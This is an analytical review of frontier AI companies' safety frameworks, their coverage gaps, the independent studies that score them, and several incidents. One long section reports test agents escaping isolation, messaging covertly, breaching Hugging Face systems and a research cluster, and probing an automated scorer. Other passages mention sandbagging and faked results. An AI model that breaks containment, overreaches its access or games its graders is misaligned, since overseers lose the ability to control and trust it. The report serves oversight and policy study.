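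The 90 days' notice would be harder to promise, because a competitor could win the customers in the meantime. A clause in Anthropic's policy might ease this kind of problem. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. But the clause applies only to the risks that the policy prioritises, so the policy wouldn't require Anthropic to respond if OpenAI made a promise about jobs.

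Naming a responsible party is the easiest part. GovAI notes that even the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer now approves decisions on development and deployment, reviews major contracts, and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

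These people would need a wider remit and different advice. OpenAI's group can already consult independent specialists who needn't know about AI, so these could include labour economists. But Anthropic's outside reviewers must have significant experience of evaluating dangerous abilities and tendencies in AI.

Either company could therefore use its existing measures and officers to make a weak commitment now, one that requires only publication in response to job losses. A commitment to delay a release would need much better evidence of what had caused the losses.

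### Human autonomy

The losses of autonomy the Report warns about can be ordinary. A student who has a chatbot write every essay may get less practice at building an argument. An accountant may stop checking a model's figures because they have usually been right, a habit that researchers call automation bias. A lonely person may spend evenings with a companion app, which plays the part of a friend or partner, and see less of other people.

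The harms in these examples can occur without anyone intending them and without the model making a mistake. The student loses practice even if every essay is excellent. The frameworks' entries on manipulation therefore cover little of the risk.

OpenAI's compliance framework defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. The student and the accountant clearly fall outside this definition. A companion app designed to keep lonely people talking might count under a broad reading, but even then it wouldn't trigger anything, because OpenAI has no public tiers for manipulation.

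Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, but it concerns misuse likely to lead to severe harm in high-stakes settings. It might apply if someone used a model to push large numbers of vulnerable people towards self-harm, though it wouldn't apply if users gradually became lonelier.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to the subject when it explains why it leaves out persuasion. The company says it continues to study its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being, and links to a study of emotional use of ChatGPT. But it has not specified any result that would make it change a model.

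The same passage mentions OpenAI's work on a technical standard for content provenance and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. Provenance labels help people recognise images and text made by AI, but they do little to help someone who depends on an AI companion and already knows it is a machine.

Anthropic's policy deals with reliance on AI in one setting. Its threshold for misaligned AI treats heavy reliance on a system as an opportunity for that system to commit sabotage. The policy also warns that AI may eventually do much of the analysis behind Anthropic's own risk assessments, and recommends very high standards of evidence in case the AI has manipulated the results. This is in effect a warning about automation bias among the staff of AI companies, but it appears only in the recommendations for the whole industry. The policy has no equivalent warning for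 workers in other fields, such as accountants.

Anthropic's customers do face some rules for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarifies these requirements, which have included review by a qualified professional. This review can protect patients from unchecked advice, but it depends on the reviewer staying alert, which automation bias undermines.

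### The environment

No framework makes a model's energy use, water use or emissions a condition for training or releasing it. The words "climate", "carbon" and "emissions" don't appear in the three texts from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report their energy use, water use and emissions outside their safety frameworks, in yearly sustainability reports. The headline figures cover the whole company, combining AI with online shopping, video or office software, so readers can't use them to work out the environmental impact of training one model. In August 2025, Google also estimated that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and about a quarter of a millilitre of water, but that estimate excludes training.

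OpenAI's policy agenda has a heading for "AI infrastructure and energy", which suggests that OpenAI treats energy mainly as something it needs to build AI, and only secondarily, if at all, as a source of environmental harm.

A commitment on energy would be easier to write than one on jobs, because a company can meter electricity directly and knows which data centres trained its model. Developers already track computing power for safety purposes. Anthropic once timed its tests partly by a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts gains in efficiency, and OpenAI's compliance framework depends on legal thresholds for computing power. A company could use similar records to set an energy limit for a training run, or promise to publish the run's total energy use before releasing the model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated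 energy consumption, but it sets no limit.

Difficulty of measurement is a real obstacle to covering jobs and loneliness, but it doesn't explain why the frameworks omit the environment. Environmental risk also differs from the risks the frameworks cover because it doesn't depend on what a model can do. Two equally capable models could use very different amounts of electricity and still fall on the same side of any capability threshold.

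### Privacy, copyright, concentration and the research divide

Privacy appears in Anthropic's policy only as a reason to redact parts of a Risk Report. OpenAI's compliance framework mentions an Information Security and Privacy Program, which protects customer data and other assets from unauthorised access. This would help against theft of customers' chats, but not against a user asking a model to work out where a stranger lives. Anthropic deals with that kind of misuse through its Usage Policy. Anthropic says the October 2026 update drew on new patterns of misuse it had observed over the past year, including in surveillance.

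Neither company's framework addresses copyright. Both mention intellectual property only to say that the company may leave details out of what it publishes to protect its own. One reason for the omission may be that the EU's code of practice covers copyright in a separate chapter, while OpenAI's compliance framework summarises only the documents that the code requires on safety and security.

The companies address market concentration only indirectly. Anthropic recommends that regulators spare smaller developers from unnecessary work, and it praised California's law for exempting smaller companies. The first of the five principles in OpenAI's policy agenda is "Democratization". None of this addresses the single points of failure that the January 2025 edition warns about, where many hospitals or banks rely on the same model and a fault in it reaches all of them at once.

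None of the frameworks addresses the global divide in AI research. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, but that concerns standards, not access to the computers and data needed for research. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls for fair access to both in a foreword to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The frameworks may slightly widen the divide. If a company responds to a dangerous ability by limiting its strongest model to vetted users, researchers in countries where it has few partners are likely to be among the last to get access.

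## Independent studies that score the frameworks

Leaving out the Report's systemic risks hardly lowers a framework's score in the independent studies. The criteria in the most detailed study require a framework to cover only four of the Report's eight risks, and those four include neither of the two systemic risks.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal, by some of the same people, for applying the risk management of aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. The team did the work at SaferAI and first posted it in December 2025. The latest version notes that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but it still scores the earlier version 2.2.

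The overall score is based on four equally weighted groups of criteria. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it finds them. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

On each criterion, a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention a practice, 50% if it describes the practice reasonably well but with important gaps, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The researchers published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with quotations where they found relevant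 text, so readers can check the scoring.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so the scores are low partly because they compare a young industry with much older ones. The 54% figure is more informative, because each of those practices already appears in at least one company's framework. However, it can't show what companies could do about a risk that all of them leave out.

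The study has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. It scores written promises, so a careless company with a detailed framework can outscore a careful one with a vague framework. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework promised to share test results. The scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good, so a company can get credit for a clear threshold that is far too high. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

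### The four risks the study expects

One criterion directly concerns the range of known risks a framework covers. According to its checklist, a framework should cover the main risks in the research literature, which for chatbots include four domains:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- manipulation or persuasion
- loss of control, including automated AI research.

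A framework earns more credit if it breaks loss of control into parts, such as autonomous replication and deception, or cites the literature used to choose its risks. A company can make up for omitting a domain by justifying the omission well. A separate criterion also covers this justification.

The four domains match three of the Report's four malicious-use risks and one of its two malfunctions. The checklist omits criminal content, reliability failures, the labour market and human autonomy, as well as all six risks that appear only in the January 2025 edition. A framework could therefore get full marks for covering known risks without mentioning half the risks on the Report's current list.

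Two of the three sources the checklist gives as examples, taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues (2022) and Slattery and colleagues (2024), include socioeconomic and environmental harms, so its list of risks could have been longer. The narrower list makes sense because Stelling and colleagues were assessing policies on catastrophic risk. But a high score for coverage means only that a framework is broad for a policy on catastrophic risk, not that it covers the risks of general-purpose AI.

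### Meta's score, step by step

Meta's framework, which covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, scored 25% on this criterion. Stelling and colleagues gave it partial credit for those domains and noted that it left out nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, loss of control and automated AI research. They also found no reference to the literature and no explanation of why Meta chose these domains.

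Meta scored 10% on the companion criterion, which is about justifying what a framework excludes. It had published four tests for including a risk, among them that the harm must be catastrophic and impossible with existing tools, but it didn't say which test each excluded risk had failed.

The two scores count equally, so Meta scored 17.5% for known risks, which make up 40% of the risk identification score. Finding unknown risks makes up another 20%, and Meta scored zero on it. The remaining 40% is for modelling how harm could happen, where Meta's 41% was the best result of the twelve. Together, these give Meta about 23% for risk identification. Its overall score of 21% is the average of that figure and its scores of 27% for analysis, 20% for treatment and 15% for governance.

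The criterion on coverage counts for only 5% of the overall score (half of 40% of a quarter), so breadth has little effect on the result. If Meta had covered every expected risk perfectly, its overall score would have risen by less than four points, to about 25%. Google DeepMind scored 75% for coverage but finished one point behind Meta overall.

According to quotations in the study, one of the three cyber outcomes that Meta's 2025 framework aimed to prevent was "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams". Meta's thresholds depended on how much a model would help bring about such outcomes, so Meta did track fraud, at least on a very large scale. Meta's was the only one of the frameworks with such a threshold. The table on malicious use follows METR's list of domains, which doesn't show this detail, so its "absent" for Meta under criminal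 content should read "tracked" for large-scale fraud.

### Coverage scores beside the Report's list

The table below lists the scores and how many of the eight risks in the 2026 edition each framework tracked or named. The counts are based on the version of each framework that Stelling and colleagues scored. They use the same classification as the earlier tables, with the correction for Meta.

| Developer | Overall score | Score for coverage of known risks | Report's risks tracked or named (of 8) |
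|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 3 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 3 |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 4 |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 75% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 3 |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 3 |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 3 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 3 |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 3 |
| Naver | 10% | 25% | 2 |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 3 |

Google DeepMind is one of the broadest on both measures. It was the only company that Stelling and colleagues credited with all four expected domains. G42 matches it in the count only because the count includes manipulation and autonomous operation, which G42 names but does not track.

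OpenAI and Cohere each cover three of the Report's risks, but in the study OpenAI got 75% for coverage and Cohere got 10%. Cohere's three are cyberattacks, criminal content and reliability failures, and only cyberattacks are on the study's checklist. Cohere also names illegal discrimination, which doesn't count towards either measure. OpenAI covers three of the expected domains and got credit for dividing loss of control into topics such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI treats these topics as research categories, without thresholds, so a company can raise its score by naming a risk as well as by tracking it.

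Some of the coverage scores seem inconsistent. Microsoft and xAI both covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and a form of loss of control, but Microsoft got 25% and xAI 50%. The scorers gave Amazon 25%, crediting it with covering CBRN weapons but listing nuclear and radiological risks among its omissions. Google DeepMind got 10% for justifying exclusions, although any company that covers all four domains and divides up loss of control appears to earn credit under the checklist. A gap of 25 points on this criterion may therefore reflect the scorers' judgement more than a difference in breadth.

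The study is more convincing on two broader points that affect coverage. Companies seldom explain what they leave out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for doing so. They also rarely promise to look for new kinds of risk before release. Nine companies scored 0% for this, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a dedicated process for adding new categories of risk, but the 2025 version dropped it. A company without such a process is unlikely to notice a risk that its original list missed.

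Most of the frameworks with an entry for loss of control said little about what the company would do once a model became capable of it, so calling the risk "tracked" may overstate how well they cover it. The study's term for measures against this risk is "assurance processes", meaning evidence that a model won't cause harm even if it could. Their median score was 6%, the lowest for any kind of safeguard.

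### METR's tables of common elements

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the frameworks at length and tabulates which of nine elements each contains, but doesn't score them. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, and nine have rules on when to run tests. Only seven say that the company will try to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it.

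METR's second table lists the dangers each framework covers, in wording close to the company's own. It is more useful than a score for finding gaps because readers can compare the entries with the Report's list. For example, the table shows that Cohere lists insecure code and that no company lists effects on jobs. But the entries are brief, so Meta's threshold for fraud appears only as "cybersecurity".

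A framework can also address an element with almost no detail. METR counts xAI among the companies that address weight security, while Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for containment measures because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR also lists OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as addressing how often they test, but SaferAI, whose criterion called for a regular schedule, gave all three 0% for this. The results are compatible because METR recorded whether a subject appeared, while SaferAI judged how much the company had promised. A company may therefore be listed in METR's table as covering a risk even if its framework says as little about that risk as xAI's does about security.

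### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, published in July, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven AI researchers and governance experts graded each company in every domain. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

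The domain most relevant to breadth is risk assessment, which covers tests that companies have actually carried out on their leading models. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and outside reviews. The index's summary comments on the breadth of several companies' tests or frameworks:

| Developer | Grade for risk assessment | Comment related to breadth |
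|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Solid tests for autonomous research, scheming and misalignment |
| OpenAI | C+ | Comparatively broad, with a wider set of tests |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment |
| Meta | D+ | More detail on identifying risks and modelling threats |
| xAI | D- | "Gaping holes", with no data on automated AI research |
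| Alibaba Cloud | F | More open than its peers about misaligned tendencies in its models |

Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral also got an F for risk assessment, and the summary has no similar comment on the breadth of their tests. It calls on all three, and Alibaba Cloud, to publish a full safety framework. The comments on the leading companies concern much the same dangers as SaferAI's checklist, so "broad" here again means broad only within catastrophic risk.

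The rest of the index covers more of the Report's risks than the other studies do. Its domain on current harms includes user privacy, watermarks, safety benchmarks and how companies respond to serious incidents. These relate to privacy, criminal content and reliability, but the grades are for companies and their models, regardless of what the frameworks promise. None of the 37 indicators is about the labour market, the environment or copyright.

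The panel also graded the frameworks, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. SaferAI's scores rank the five companies in the same order, except that Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the index's four indicators for frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four groups of criteria. The panel's grades are also harder to check than SaferAI's scores, because the panel members chose their own weights and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

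The index is more up to date, however. Stelling and colleagues found no mention of loss of control in Meta's 2025 framework, while the Future of Life Institute lists Meta's "loss-of-control provisions" among the industry's constructive attempts to address existential safety. Meta replaced its framework between the two assessments, in April 2026, and probably added the provisions then. If so, the "absent" for Meta in the table on loss of control is out of date, because it describes the 2025 text.

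### Changes that companies do not announce

When a company issues a new framework under a new name, as Meta did, readers at least know to check for changes. Zhu measured how often companies change their commitments without clearly saying so. The study uses 43 versions of the twelve frameworks, along with whatever each company published to explain its revisions. Seven companies had at least two labelled versions to compare.

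Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions, one commitment at a time, producing 710 entries. Each entry records whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added the commitment. A change counts as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

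The result is the "silent revision rate", the share of material changes that a company's explanation does not disclose. The strict rate includes changes that the explanation mentions only vaguely, while the lenient rate includes only those it omits. If a company makes ten material changes and its explanation clearly identifies four, refers vaguely to three, and omits three, the strict rate is 60% and the lenient rate is 30%.

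In the actual revisions, 64% of material changes went unannounced under the strict measure (95% confidence interval 59 to 69%) and 30% under the lenient one. The measures differ on about a third of the changes, which companies mentioned too vaguely for a reader to know what had happened. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

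The number of separate changes an explanation listed mattered more than its form. Marked-up copies of the text work best, though they still leave readers to work out which edits matter. Anthropic's marked-up copy of version 3.1 of its policy showed all five material changes from version 3.0, but the changelog and version history alone did not clearly identify two of them. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

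The coding method is a reason for caution about the exact percentages. A language model from the Claude family did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Repeat runs by the same model agreed closely on whether a change was material, but less closely on whether the company had announced it. No second person coded the changes independently. Commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened, which raises the share of weakenings somewhat. Zhu's review also moved 46 changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which lowered the lenient rate but did not change the strict one.

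The 64% also doesn't measure how often companies silently add or drop a whole risk. Companies tend to announce changes that large, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion. Smaller edits can still make a coverage table misleading, because the meaning of an entry like "tracked" depends on the exact threshold and response. Stelling and colleagues report that Google DeepMind merged two cyber thresholds into one and removed their numerical benchmarks when it moved from version 2.0 to 3.0, and that xAI changed "would" to "may" in many of its promises between February and August 2025. A table would show both companies as tracking cyberattacks before and after these revisions, even though their promises had become weaker.

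Companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number, as Meta did in March 2025. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had put an altered file at the same address or under the same version label.

Stelling and colleagues are careful, but they seem to have missed a change in summarizing Google DeepMind's strengths. They praise the company for three named councils that take part in decisions about risk. Elsewhere in the study, they report that version 3.0 of its framework, the one they scored, replaced the councils' names with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

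California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks, and signatories to the EU's code of practice must send each update to the AI Office. As Zhu points out, neither requires a list of what changed. A company can therefore explain why it revised its framework without mentioning that it changed a commitment the reader cares about.

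### What can stand in for a full score

No study seems to have scored the frameworks against the Report's full list of risks. None of the four described here does. Stelling and colleagues review earlier ratings and proposed rubrics, including an A-to-F scheme with seven criteria and a set of nine criteria such as clarity and robustness, but don't describe any of them as using the Report's list.

SaferAI's coverage scores are a reasonable proxy for how well the frameworks cover the Report's catastrophic risks, as long as small differences are given little weight. For criminal content, reliability and bias, the best evidence is METR's list of dangers and the quotations in SaferAI's study. The Future of Life Institute's grades give some idea of whether a company tests for the dangers it names. There is no existing score for jobs or human autonomy, so the only way to establish that the frameworks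 omit these risks is to read their texts.

These sources aren't fully independent of the Report, because some of the same people worked on both. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, the study's corresponding author, helped write the Report's 2026 edition. Ben Bucknall, who also helped write that edition, co-wrote a separate review of emerging practices in the frameworks. Two of the seven members of the Future of Life Institute's panel, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, belong to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Stelling and colleagues also cite the Report.

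The overlap matters most for judgements about what a good framework should contain. For instance, when the Report and SaferAI both criticise the lack of numerical risk limits, their agreement counts as less than two independent opinions. The overlap matters much less for whether a framework mentions a risk, because anyone can look up the quoted passage.

If SaferAI added the labour market and human autonomy to its four expected domains and weighted all six equally, every company would get zero on the two new ones. By a rough calculation, the ranking would stay the same, but the top coverage score, shared by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, would fall from 75% to 50%. Adding criminal content and reliability as well could change the ranking, because Cohere would then get credit for the risks it names.

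## What incidents and measured effects show about the gaps

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was one of the best-documented AI incidents of the year. It involved a risk that OpenAI's framework partly tracked, and it happened during the kind of test that the framework calls for. Other harms since 2025 fall under risks that the frameworks leave out, where the case against the frameworks is more mixed.

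A harm counts against a framework only if a threshold that the developer set in advance could have prevented or reduced it, so the text's failure to mention a harm is not enough. The table applies this test to six cases.

| Case | Did the frameworks track the risk? | Could a threshold have reduced the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Partly (OpenAI) | Yes, if it had triggered monitoring OpenAI already had |
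| Grok makes sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026 | No (xAI) | Yes, through a test before the feature launched |
| AI out-argues human experts, 2026 | Only Google DeepMind has a threshold | Unclear, because the experiments measured persuasion, not harm |
| Invented references in a government report, 2025 | No (OpenAI) | Perhaps slightly |
| Lower employment of young workers in exposed jobs | No | No evidence yet |
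| Growing electricity use by data centres | No | Only a small part, for any one company |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

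Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its agents left messages for one another in a shared internal service, then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between 10 and 12 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. Over the following week, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

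Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and connected them to the intrusion a day later. It reported no effect on its customers' data.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack.

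METR also corrected OpenAI's (2026) first account, from July, which said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks. But in their messages they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the data, and the attack grew out of their joint effort to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve any scores.

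If the agents had only been looking for answers, hiding the answers better might have been enough to prevent this behaviour. An effort to fool the scorer suggests a problem with training, which rewards a model for whatever the scorer accepts. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had then reinforced the probing.

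METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier signs during training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had so much text to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The counts are therefore approximate, but both companies confirmed that the break-in happened.

### Why partial tracking did not prevent it

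OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had anticipated something close to this. Its cybersecurity entry warns that a model able to bypass isolation or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. For a model with High ability in cybersecurity, the framework requires security controls during development, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The framework can also apply to agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

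But the framework doesn't clearly treat a test as a deployment. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which is large-scale by ordinary standards, but it did so to measure them, not to put them to work. The framework lets OpenAI pick a checkpoint during development if its forecasts point to a severe risk, and leaves unclear cases to the company's Safety Advisory Group. These clauses allowed OpenAI to apply the stronger safeguards, but it's hard to show that they required it to.

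The framework's rules also make such tests risky. To measure a model's full ability, testers must use a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so the model may be at its most dangerous during testing. The framework's chapter on measuring capabilities explains how to bring out a model's abilities but has no rules for containing the model while testers do so.

A policy organised around public release will tend to miss this kind of incident. Most of the framework's safeguards against misuse are due before external deployment, and the internal model was never going to be deployed externally. OpenAI's compliance framework has a similar gap. It counts a model that evades its developer's controls as a loss-of-control risk, which fits the incident well. But OpenAI applies that framework to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. It also schedules its standard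 tests before deployment, but in July the test itself caused the damage.

OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped, such as monitoring models' written reasoning, but did not apply them to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate with some hindsight, since it already knew what to look for.

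In later tests, the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Testers could not have kept every customer protection on, because a filter that blocks hacking also prevents them from measuring it. But monitoring lets the test continue and alerts people if the model goes outside it.

Alerts are useful only if someone acts on them, though, and OpenAI continued its tests after several. An internal team noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on 27 June, and they traced it to the agents but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected service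 and the tests resumed, because the people leading the response did not understand what the earlier messages meant.

To fix that, OpenAI needed a rule about who must stop a test and on what evidence, which no capability threshold would have provided. It has since set out which teams have to respond to an alert and who can halt or restart a run.

The incident therefore counts against the framework, even though the harm was tiny compared with the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. For a model that might act on its own, the framework lists several arguments a company could use to show that the model is safe, including that it lacks access to the channels it would need to cause harm and that people and other AI systems reliably oversee it. OpenAI relied mostly on lack of access in these evaluations, and that safeguard failed. OpenAI would depend on the same kind of isolation to contain a model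 that could do far more damage.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic looked for similar events and found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during an evaluation, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists governing internal deployment as its first policy recommendation.

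### A misaligned model or a careless company

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the break-in. The panel's press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), quotes its co-chair, Bengio, as saying that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together in a real system outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

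The panel defines loss of control as when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The break-in fits this definition at least for a time, since OpenAI did not stop the runs until more than a week after the attack began. It doesn't meet the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI regained control. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but notes that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

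Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this reading. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their account, the company gave agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced few norms, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also object to passages in the brief that attribute motives to the agents, such as a willingness to make sacrifices for the group, because they consider a model's written reasoning to be plausible text, not a record of intentions. They would rather rely on ordinary corporate liability, which doesn't depend on disputed forecasts of catastrophe.

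The impossible tasks, the missed warnings and the hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's normal setup all support Tucker and colleagues' explanation. But the surroundings don't explain everything, because some agents found the same message board, called what was happening there unethical and declined to take part. And if training had made the model more inclined to probe its limits, a better-built test environment would have contained that tendency without removing it. The panel includes both explanations in its account, calling neglected basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson and the effect of training the more serious concern.

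The two readings have similar implications for the frameworks. If the model was at fault, OpenAI needed a commitment to look for dangerous tendencies before running tens of thousands of copies with reduced safeguards, and if the company was at fault, it needed a commitment to act on warnings. Liability could give OpenAI a reason to keep either commitment, but courts normally get involved only after the harm.

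### Sexual images made with Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's model, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the results publicly. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the users' requests, so the total includes an unknown number of images that weren't based on a photograph of a real person.

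xAI's 2025 framework did not cover sexual images. A threshold based on new abilities might not have helped, because other tools could already make such pictures. The new part was the setting. Anyone could request an image in a public reply, and the person in the photograph might find it under their own post.

A company can test for that before it launches a feature. OpenAI's framework, for example, treats a significant new feature as a possible reason to reassess a released model. If xAI had promised to measure how often Grok would undress a real person on request, and to hold the feature back if the rate exceeded some low limit, a few hundred test requests would probably have triggered that promise. In January, after governments protested, X limited the feature to paying users and then announced a block on such edits of real people. xAI could have tried that safeguard earlier. Of the harms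 that the frameworks leave out, this is the clearest example of one that a threshold could have reduced.

### Experiments on persuasion

Two experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how well AI can persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June study by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

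Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a slower form of persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 participants, published in November as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

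Together, the results suggest that open argument has a stronger effect than hidden, gradual influence, at least on a policy question of this kind. The hidden influence had very little effect, though people may find it more sinister. A company writing a threshold for manipulation would therefore do well to test direct persuasion first.

The June study is further evidence that a developer can test persuasion before release, since the researchers compared AI with expert humans under controlled conditions. A developer could run the same comparison and decide in advance what result would be too high.

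But neither experiment measured harm. A donation may do a great deal of good, and a changed opinion on economic policy may be an improvement. Google DeepMind's threshold requires likely severe harm, so strong results like these would not be enough to meet it. The results are a good reason to measure persuasion, but they don't show that leaving it out has already hurt anyone.

### Invented references in a government report

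In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In a corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The government said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

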